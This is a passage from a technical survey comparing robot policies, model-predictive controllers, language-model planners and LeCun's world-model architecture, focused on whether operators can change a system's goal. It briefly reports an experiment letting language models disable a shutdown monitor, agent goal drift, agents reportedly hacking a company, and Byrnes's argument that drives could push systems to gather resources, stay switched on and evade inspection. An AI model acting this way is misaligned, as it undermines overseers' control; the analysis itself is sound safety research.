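On Object tasks with swapped positions, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 16.6% to 40.8%. The gripper reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the weights 5 and 1 using some of the same tasks and starting positions. On attempts where both were different, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, the fairer estimate of the gain. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each computation took roughly 50% longer.

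The method can only strengthen a connection that the network already makes between a name and an object. It added no successful reaches in the swapped scenes for barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the bottle. In π0, where attention does not follow moved objects, it raised successful reaches only from 0 to 6 of 500. Distance also limits the method. When the researchers moved targets in Goal scenes by more than 30 centimetres, the arm reached 50% of them, compared with 24% without the method. Pushing the arm in the true direction of the object raised this to 81%, so the network's own signal was often too weak.

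Across three suites, the method raised success from 31.7% to 44.7% when objects were moved, but only from 29.6% to 34.3% when instructions were changed. The gain with changed instructions is the relevant one for an operator who wants to give a robot a new goal.

### Training that makes the goal count

Other groups changed how the model is trained. Lian and colleagues had their model predict the instruction twice, once from the image alone and once from the image plus the internal features it uses to choose actions. They rewarded the model for making the second prediction better than the first, which pushes those features to carry information about the instruction that the image does not already reveal. On four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. In tests on a real arm with a block whose colour was not in the training data, successes rose from 2 to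 9 out of 30. The gain was smaller on RoboCasa, where language had made little difference, with success rising from 47.8% to 52.6%.

Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each in words, and pretrained a model on the words and movements without any images. Without images, the model had to link the words to the movement. Mixing these segments with ordinary demonstrations raised average success on real-robot tasks to 83.3%, 45 percentage points more than without pretraining. These figures measure overall task success, not how often the robot switched to a new goal when given one.

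The training method of Chen and colleagues follows most directly from the underspecification argument. If a lookup fits the data because each instruction comes with a single movement, the remedy is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes. In simulation they mirrored a scene, mirrored the path of the gripper, replayed it, and kept the attempts that succeeded. They then trained on each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update, with the summed error

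L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′),

where the instruction ℓ is the same in both terms while the scene and the movement differ.

The differences between scenes have to be visible to the network. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, presumably because the network received contradictory movements for scenes it could hardly tell apart. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, avoided the problem.

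They tested the method on a real arm that had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. Both training sets contained 400 demonstrations. The standard set had 100 for each object in a single layout, and the varied set had 25 for each object in each of four layouts. When the objects and box were in positions that weren't in any training layout, the standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the policy with paired training succeeded in 35. A policy trained on varied layouts without pairing succeeded in 30, so most of the improvement came from the data, and the remaining difference of five trials could be due to chance. On the original layout, the standard policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the policy with paired training succeeded in 37.

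More demonstrations of the usual kind do not have this effect. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original LIBERO data they used from 25% to 100%, success on swapped and changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on ordinary ones. A round of reinforcement learning on the original tasks also left success on the swapped and changed tasks almost unchanged. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the original data already include the same instruction in different scenes, and pairing those demonstrations during training was enough to raise the share of five-task sequences the robot completed from 58% to 76%.

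The paired method again helped less with changed instructions than with moved objects. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, it raised π0.5's success rate from 36% to 59% when objects were swapped, but only from 21% to 28% when the task changed. The added demonstrations varied the positions of objects but kept each instruction fixed, so they did little to teach the network what a new instruction meant.

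The Spatial suite shows how much the result depends on the training data. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 wrongly completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts before the repair and in 3 after it. When the instruction named a new object to pick up, the arm still took the black bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names that bowl, so the network had never needed to use the word. Unlike a planner, the policy therefore depended on which goals had appeared in training. Operators could change the parts of the goal that varied in the demonstrations much more reliably than the parts that did not.

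Nearly all of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tabletop tasks, mostly in simulation. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test general-purpose policies without such fine-tuning, whose training data may include the same words and objects in many more combinations.

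## Neural networks compared with planners and controllers

The robot policies in the LIBERO tests learned from human demonstrations, so researchers had no planner's answers to compare them with. Other groups have trained networks to copy an existing controller, or have given networks and planners the same tasks. These studies make it easier to see which properties of a planner or controller a network keeps.

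### Controllers computed in advance

An MPC controller has one action for each state, so engineers can in principle compute all the actions before the machine starts. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) shows how to do this for linear models with quadratic costs. The states divide into regions, and a linear formula gives the best action within each region. One controller described earlier, which steers the system x' = x + u to zero, has three regions: the action is 1 if x is below −5/3, −3x/5 if x is between −5/3 and 5/3, and −1 if x is above 5/3.

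Engineers call this explicit MPC. The running controller only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula. Because the precomputed table gives the same action as the search in every state, every proof about the search also holds for the table.

However, a precomputed table may no longer take the goal as an input. The table above always steers to zero. To let operators choose a setpoint r, engineers must compute the table with r as another input, which here gives −3(x − r)/5 within the same range. A change they did not plan for, such as a new weight in the cost function, requires a new table, whereas an ordinary MPC would use the new weight at its next step.

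Tables also become too large. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) notes that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and that the method does not extend easily to nonlinear models. Many engineers therefore solve the MPC problem for a large sample of states and train a neural network to reproduce the solutions.

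### Small errors near a limit

Suppose a network copies the controller of the cart that starts at position 0 with a velocity of 4, where only full braking stops it at the wall at 10. If the network outputs −0.99 instead of −1 at the first step, an error of 1%, the cart passes through 4, 7.01 and 9.02 and then crashes, because even with full braking from then on it would need until 10.03 to stop. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) makes the general point that small approximation errors alone don't guarantee that a controller will respect its limits or settle at its setpoint.

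In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) measured how often neural networks trained to approximate MPC stayed within the system's limits in simulation. One network controlled a chemical reactor. Another, trained on 9.6 million solved MPC problems, flew a quadcopter near a wall. From starting states where the MPC had a valid plan, the reactor network stayed within the limits in 99.9% of runs, but the quadcopter network did so in only 84.8%.

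### Error bounds, tests and fallbacks

One way to get guarantees for a network that imitates MPC is to train it on a controller that tolerates small errors. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) treated the network's error as a disturbance. They designed a robust MPC that stays within its constraints even if every action is off by up to η = 0.0051, then trained a network with about 100 neurons on 1.6 million of its outputs. The proof for the robust MPC also covers the network as long as the network's error stays below η.

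To test whether it does, they simulated a reactor from random starting states and counted a run as a pass if the error never exceeded η. If a share m of p runs passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

m − √( ln(2/δ) / 2p ).

Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. The margin of error at 99% confidence is 0.87 percentage points, so we can be 99% confident that at least 99% of starting states are safe. The network took 3 milliseconds to compute an action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC, but the preparation took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

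This is weaker than the original guarantee, which covered every feasible starting state. Up to 1% of starting states may lead to failure, and the test does not identify which ones. The figure holds only if the machine starts from the same mix of states as the test runs. High levels of confidence can be hard to reach. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes a controller from 2020 that worked well but had trouble passing such a test at high probability levels. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), a network succeeded in 97.99% of 35,000 test runs. That rate may still be an improvement for a cheap power tool, because the ordinary speed controller in the same study broke the limits repeatedly.

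Alsmeier and colleagues replaced the statistical test with a bound for every state. A network's error at a state can't be much larger than its error at a nearby training sample if neither the network nor the MPC changes its answer too quickly in between. If their answers change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then at a distance d from the nearest sample

error ≤ (error at the sample) + (L₁ + L₂)·d.

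For a reactor with four state variables, the allowed error was 0.05 in total and 0.01 at the samples. L₁ was 3.5 and L₂ about 3.15, so every state had to be within 0.006 of a sample. Covering the feasible region this densely took 6.4 million samples. In 100 simulated runs, the network broke no limits and was about 35 times faster than the MPC. The guarantee still depends on L₂, which was estimated numerically at 10,000 points. It also requires each state to have a sample in the same smooth region of the MPC's answers, which dense coverage alone does not ensure.

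The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a network that takes its goal as an input needs many more of them. Alsmeier and colleagues used a single fixed setpoint. If their network also took one setpoint that could vary as widely as one of the concentrations, keeping the same spacing would require more than 60 times as many samples. An MPC that accepts a new setpoint does not need any of these samples.

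Hose and colleagues instead checked the network while it was running. Their network outputs a whole plan, and a short simulation tests whether the plan respects the limits and ends in the terminal set. The controller uses the plan only if it passes and does at least as well on the MPC objective as the rest of the previous plan, extended by one safe step. Otherwise it falls back on that extended plan, as in the feasibility proof for MPC. With this check, the quadcopter and the reactor stayed within their limits in every run. The quadcopter used the fallback 8% of the time and the reactor 49%, almost always because the network's plan did worse on the objective rather than because it was unsafe. Running the network and the check was thousands of times faster than solving the MPC problem.

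This fully restores the guarantee if the system starts with a valid plan and the model is exact. But the check can only reject plans. If an operator chose a setpoint that the network was not trained on, the network would still have to produce a plan for reaching it, and the check could not ensure that it did.

A weaker guarantee of progress towards the setpoint can also hold. Wang and colleagues proved that if a network's plans always respect the limits and cost at most a fixed amount β more than the best plan, the machine ends up in a region around the setpoint with a radius proportional to √β. They acknowledge that their method for certifying β does not yet establish this result for a real network, because it uses random samples and allows exceptions.

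Some neural networks trained to copy a controller still take the goal as an input. The network in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) takes both the state of a robot arm and the desired position. The desired position stayed constant during each run of the statistical test, so the guarantee does not directly cover cases where an operator changes the goal while the arm is moving.

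Each of these networks is small and is used on a single machine. None could affect its operators, so the experiments provide no evidence about resistance to a new goal.

### A drone race without a planned path

Copying an MPC keeps its objective. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared MPC with a network that learned from a different objective. A drone had to fly through seven gates in order as quickly as possible. They tested three controllers:

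- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, and an MPC then follows it, aiming to be at each point at the planned time.
- Contouring control also uses an MPC and a planned path, but it chooses its own timing and trades progress along the path against distance from it.
- A small network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, has no planned path. At each step its reward was the distance it had gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating. A collision cost 10 points.

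All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights, with 50 starting positions for each simulator:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
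| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The MPCs were faster when the model was nearly right and failed when it was not. The fastest flight uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct an error. Earlier teams had made both MPC methods dependable on a real drone by flying it more slowly. With a cap on thrust, trajectory tracking finished every lap, averaging 6.12 seconds, and contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it.

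Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to explain the difference. They first trained a network to follow the same planned trajectory as the MPC, with the same cost function. It followed the trajectory less accurately than the MPC, and both failed in the realistic simulator. They then used one learning algorithm to train two networks, one rewarded for following the trajectory and the other for progress towards the gates. Only the second succeeded in the realistic simulator. They concluded that reinforcement learning performed better because it optimised a better objective, not because it was a better optimiser. A drone blown off its path should often take a new line to the gate, but a tracking cost function penalises this.

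The better objective was unsuitable for the MPC solvers in the study, which need smooth and preferably convex cost functions. This may be a limit of those solvers rather than of planning in general. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025) describes a controller that plans by sampling many action sequences from a model, so it does not need a reference trajectory. In simulation, it was competitive with a specialised contouring controller.

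The neural network, which has no explicit plan, was the easiest of the three methods to adapt to a new track. It has to be retrained, which took ten minutes on an ordinary workstation for the track where it beat three champion human pilots. Trajectory tracking needs hours of computation to find the fastest flight around a new track. Contouring control gets its path quickly, but an expert has to tune its weights at the track.

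But retraining produces a new function that engineers have to test again, and an operator can't do it in mid-flight. The network does take the positions of the next two gates as input, so someone could move the gates. Song and colleagues did not test a trained network on a track it had not seen, so how well it would follow moved gates is unknown. The other objectives it was trained on are not inputs. An operator who wanted a wider margin from the gates could change a weight in the MPC's cost function, but would have to retrain the network. Training also only penalized collisions, and no constraint enforces avoidance in flight.

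The engineers gained speed and robustness but gave up a trajectory that people could inspect and replace. Others have made the same choice, and *Race to Recovery* (2026), which covers racing and drifting, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of handling. An explicit objective is therefore easiest to keep where a slower or more cautious machine is good enough.

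### Language models as planners

Unlike these small controllers, frontier language models can take almost any task as text. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with classical planners on the same PDDL files. The test set had 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and controlling lifts. The models worked without tools, and the plan checker VAL tested every plan they produced. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

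In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the formal structure, but it deprives a language model of the meaning of words such as "truck" and "drive". The numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, were:

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
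| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model solved more tasks than two winners of the 2023 competition, and newer models have appeared since. Some plans had hundreds of steps. Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the best planner solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

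The disguise did not always work. In four domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original domain from its structure in its written reasoning, for example recognising a grid with things to push as Sokoban. It may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data for those domains. In the other four it never identified the domain, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so memory of the domains can't explain most of its success.

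A language model used this way still takes its goal as an input, as a planner does, so an operator can change the goal by editing the task file. The model alone is not sound, because it may return a plan that fails, but checking its plans with VAL restores soundness. Before anyone carries out a plan, VAL checks it against the task file and rejects it if it pursues a different goal or breaks a limit written there. This is a considerable advantage over the robot policies that carried out a familiar task instead of the requested one, since they turned each instruction directly into movement and left no plan to check.

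Completeness is harder to recover, because a language model's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists. Planners with a time limit are also incomplete, so the difference is smaller in practice. Classical planners are far better at proving that a plan is the shortest possible. They also typically solved tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

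### Plans inside a network

A network may also plan without outputting the plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a hand-written model or search procedure. The paper reports that the network has an internal representation of a plan, which predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and influences them. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and the plan improves over the first few steps.

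Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels of the network's memory each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network extends paths of these values forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and puts negative values at obstacles. The connections between the channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a learned action model.

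This small network therefore has rough equivalents of a planner's model, search and plan, but it has no separate goal input. The marked squares are part of the picture of the level, so a new level can put them elsewhere, but the aim of getting boxes onto them is built into the trained connections. An operator who wanted the boxes along the left wall, where there were no marked squares, could enter this goal in a PDDL file for a planner but could not give it to the network. Finding that a network plans therefore does not establish that anyone can give it a new objective.

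### Goals that fade during a long task

A language-model agent, which acts in many steps instead of writing one plan, takes its goal as an input from its operator's prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied whether agents keep pursuing such a goal. They define goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when the environment presents competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end.

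All the tested agents drifted from their goals more when a long task required them to adapt and when they faced adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Further experiments suggested that agents drift because they become more likely to continue the patterns in the record of a task as it grows longer. An agent that has spent many steps on one goal has a long record of actions that served that goal.

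In a classical planner or model-predictive controller, earlier goals have no effect on the search. A controller's setpoint has the same weight in the cost function after a year as on the first day. A new instruction to a language-model agent is added as text to a context that usually still contains the old instruction and everything the agent did to carry it out. The operator can change the goal just as easily, but whether the agent keeps pursuing the new one depends on how training led the model to weigh the two instructions.

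The models that Arike and colleagues tested are more than a year and a half old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on their work, also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. Developers can reduce the risk by starting a fresh context for each new goal, but the agent then loses what it learned during the task unless someone passes it on.

Neither drift nor the robot policies' failures amount to resistance. Hudson's coding experiment comes closer to testing for resistance, because it let language models disable the monitor that would shut them down.

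## Explicit planning with a learned model and a learned cost

Developers can keep a planner's search and train networks to supply its model and cost function, rather than train a network to replace the search. The operator's goal is then a direct input to the search, as in a classical planner or model-predictive control. LeCun wants to build far more general AI this way. Smaller such systems already move robot arms towards new goals without retraining, but in tests the search has also returned plans that work only inside the learned model.

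### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

In his 2024 lecture, LeCun gave such a system these main parts:

- Perception turns sensor data into a description of the current state.
- The world model predicts the state that follows an imagined action. Applied repeatedly, it predicts the results of a whole sequence.
- The task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal.
- Immutable guardrail objectives score every predicted state along the way.
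- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score.

If s₁, …, s_N are the predicted states, T is the task objective and G₁, G₂ and so on are the guardrails, the actor minimises

T(s_N) + Σ [ G₁(sₖ) + G₂(sₖ) + … ], summed over the steps k = 1, …, N.

LeCun recommended giving up reinforcement learning in favour of this form of MPC, except to adjust the world model or the cost estimates when a plan turns out differently than predicted.

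Long tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example, a person wants to get from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and makes reaching the airport a subtask. A lower level then minimises the distance to the airport, which involves going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

LeCun claims that such systems, unlike language models, are controllable and safe "by design". In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that a prompt specifies a language model's objective only weakly, because the prompt's effect depends on training. He said his system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". Designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", he added, but it is feasible, and he compared the risk of harm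 to the risk that the next jetliner you board will blow up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee than "subject to the guardrails" suggests. A guardrail that is one term in a sum is a soft constraint, and as with the cart and the painted line, a more distant goal can make crossing it worth the penalty. If the guardrails are hard constraints, the search may find no plan. In both cases, the guardrails apply to the states the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens.

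LeCun has since left Meta after 12 years to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). On its website, AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial process control, the field where MPC began, first among its intended applications. It reports no tests of the guardrails on the site.

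Forlini asked Yann LeCun about recent incidents with AI agents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. On 12 October 2026 he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026). A sandbox is a safety layer independent of the agent, so a better one would contain an agent of any design. The incidents therefore lend little support to the claim that an objective-driven system would be safe by itself.

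### A robot arm that plans towards a photograph

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a working system with some of these parts. Its name comes from LeCun's "joint embedding predictive architecture", in which a network predicts a compact description of what a video will show and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presented the system as a step towards AI agents that operate in the physical world. The version that controls robots, V-JEPA 2-AC, works as follows:

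1. Developers train an encoder on a large collection of videos. It turns a picture into a set of numerical features.
2. They freeze the encoder and train a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current features, the arm's position and a movement, it predicts the features of the next picture. The recordings include failures and carry no labels for the task.
3. The operator supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into features z_g.
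4. The planner draws 800 random movements, predicts the result of each and measures its distance from z_g. It then draws new movements around the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds. This search is the cross-entropy method (CEM).
5. The arm carries out the selected movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

Planning each movement took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, it took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates.

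The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation that also accepts a goal photograph:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box to a position | 70% | 75% |
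| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The system uses the photograph only to compute the score, so an operator can replace it between movements and the next search will aim for the new one. The pick-and-place trials relied on this to use three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched photographs after four and then ten movements. These trials are better evidence that the goal can be changed during a task than the VLA experiments, which set the goal before the arm moved. But the switches followed a fixed schedule within one familiar kind of task.

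The planner fails when it is given only the final photograph. To move a cup, the arm may first have to do something that makes the scene look less like the goal. A planner with a short horizon rejects such actions, much as the cart's controller kept the cart still. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second world model that predicts further ahead and supplies intermediate goals. Given one photograph, the arm placed the cup in 70% of 50 trials and the box in 60%, while the single-level planner never succeeded. The VLA π0.5, which received written instructions instead, scored 68% and 36%.

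LeCun's original proposal for planning at several levels did not include a concrete training method, as *VJEPA* (2026) points out. *H-JEPA* (2026) provides one that trains all the levels together, with each higher level using a more abstract description of the world.

V-JEPA 2-AC and its hierarchical successor each minimise a score that measures only the distance to the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC also limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, but mainly because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model may mispredict them. Experiments with these robots therefore test LeCun's claim that such systems can be steered, but not his claim about guardrails.

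### How search finds a model's mistakes

Suppose a navigation unit compares 1,000 routes that all take exactly 60 minutes. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five minutes. The unit selects the route with the lowest estimate, which is the one with the luckiest error. For normally distributed errors, the averages are:

| Routes compared | Predicted time of the chosen route | Actual time |
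|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 47.5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1,000 | 43.8 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10,000 | 40.7 minutes | 60 minutes |

Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the selected one is biased, and the bias grows the longer the unit searches.

So far the driver only arrives later than predicted. Now add a main road that takes 50 minutes, whose time the unit predicts exactly. If the unit compares it with ten of the 60-minute routes, it picks the main road about four times in five. With all 1,000 in the comparison, at least one will almost certainly look faster, and the driver loses ten minutes. The longer search made the result worse because it covered more routes that the model could be wrong about.

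A learned model's errors are usually correlated, since it tends to make the same mistake about similar plans. This leaves fewer independent chances for an error to make a plan look better than it is, but a single large error can then draw the whole search toward the plans that share it. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, describe how an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences that prediction errors make look better than they are, and conclude that a low predicted distance from the goal is not enough evidence that a plan will reach it.

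### Planners that got worse as they searched longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in released world models. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. CEM drew 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers ran its current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30. A 60-round search ended at 28%. Meanwhile, the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

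They traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

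Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common but far from universal, so developers have to test each system for it.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, found the same problem in a faster kind of search (*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, 2025). Gradient-based planning calculates which small change to the actions would most reduce the predicted distance from the goal, makes that change and repeats. On a maze task, the predicted distance fell while the true distance did not. CEM showed almost no such gap, and they describe it as more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found no exploitation by CEM on this maze task. The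 results on Wall show that CEM is not robust on every task.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan. CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems with searches of only ten rounds and a second plan after the first. But a new plan can't undo a collision, so replanning does more to help a system reach its goal than to help it stay within a limit.

The score can mislead a search even when the prediction is right. In tests with a robot arm, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found that a common way of comparing image features gives weak guidance far from the goal. Scores calculated this way from real camera images still tracked the arm's distance from its target less closely than the paper's own measure did.

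### Remedies and what they achieved

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, all without replanning:

| Method | Success | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 30 rounds | 39% | 52% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | – |
| Actions limited to the range in the data | 52% | 37% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | – |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | – |
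| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% | 5% |

Limiting the actions keeps each action near the training data, but the search can still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On a task where an arm moves a cube, the limit left the rate of such failures at 16% and lowered success from 64% to 61%.

The disagreement penalty uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models tend to make different predictions where they have little data, so their disagreement can be used as a measure of uncertainty. DeepMind's cooling system similarly discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. Disagreement is a weaker measure when the models learn from the same faulty records, because they can all make the same mistake.

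The round-trip check uses a small extra network that takes two successive predicted states and estimates the action that would connect them. If a plan contains a push of 5 but the predicted movement corresponds to a push of 3, the check adds a penalty proportional to (5 − 3)² = 4. In these world models, one predicted step covers five actions, and many combinations with the same sum lead to the same place, so the check compares only the sums. A version that compared individual actions reached 64%. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time. It did not help significantly where the search was already sound, and on one such task success fell from 67% to 52%.

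Agrawal and colleagues trained the model on the plans that mislead it, by running the planner's action sequences in a simulator and adding the recorded outcomes to the training data. This did not improve gradient-based planning. They then changed states and actions in the training data slightly, in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict the correct result anyway. This made the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions changed. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat CEM on six simulated tasks and one real-world test, in a tenth of the time.

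All of these results are success rates on particular tasks. They don't establish a limit on how wrong the model can be, which the proofs for robust MPC require.

The experiments also concern the goal, while LeCun's guardrails are additional scores for the search to minimise. A learned guardrail might recognise a dangerous plan 99% of the time. If the search considers 1,000 dangerous plans and the errors are independent, about ten will pass, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. If those ten also have better goal scores than any safe plan, the planner will choose one of them. A guardrail's accuracy on typical plans is therefore a poor measure of how reliably it blocks dangerous plans during a search.

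### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

A perfect world model would not help if the cost were wrong. In the architecture LeCun proposed in a 2022 paper, a fixed "intrinsic cost" acts like a set of inborn drives, and a trained network called the critic estimates how much of this cost a plan will bring later. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticizes the paper, arguing that nobody knows how to write a cost for this architecture that would keep a powerful system controllable.

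LeCun's examples of drives include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes expects such drives to give a capable system reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. Whether it would also protect its goals depends on how it predicts its own future actions. Byrnes says that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to work, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell would give it similar reasons to do these things.

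Other drives would therefore have to make the system care about people or accept their control, but LeCun's paper describes these drives in only a few phrases. Byrnes guesses that LeCun meant for people to rate videos by how content the humans in them look, and for developers to train a network on the ratings, freeze it and add its output to the cost. That network might give an excellent score to people who are strapped into beds on a heroin drip and keep thanking the machine.

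Search makes such errors more likely to matter. A system that tried many ways of editing a video might find a meaningless texture that gets a record score from the frozen network. The critic could likewise overrate a plan unlike anything in its training, and a system able to invent new technology would consider many such plans. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, with the error in the cost. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, as is done to keep a robot near its training data. But he expects the obvious versions of this penalty to also stop the system from learning and inventing, which are the reasons for building it.

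Byrnes doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. His example also depends on his guess about what LeCun meant. The argument is strongest for a general-purpose system whose guardrails must capture human welfare. A controller for a chemical plant needs limits on temperature and pressure, which engineers can measure and write down. If AMI Labs starts with process control, its early products could be safe, but that wouldn't show that the general-purpose case has a solution.

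LeCun answers that progress will be gradual. In the 2025 interview, he expected systems at the level of a rat or a cat to come before human-level ones, which would leave time to make them safe, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. This approach works if the early systems fail in ways that people notice and can repair. Byrnes thinks the order is wrong. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species and says developers should work out how to make it care about people before they continue with the rest.

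### Whether people can inspect the plan

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay written soon after LeCun's proposal, argues that explicit planning makes a system much easier to inspect. The world model only predicts, so if people can interpret its states, they can see what the system plans to do and look for catastrophes before it acts. It is also clear that the system chose each action because it predicted a low-cost result. A policy that maps observations directly to actions produces no forecast that people can check.

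Readers of the essay replied that the world model is still a large mass of numbers produced by training. The essay's author conceded that if developers train all the parts together, the world model might start to influence decisions on its own, so that its forecasts no longer show what the system plans to do. A sufficiently capable system might also learn to predict the inspection and avoid it.

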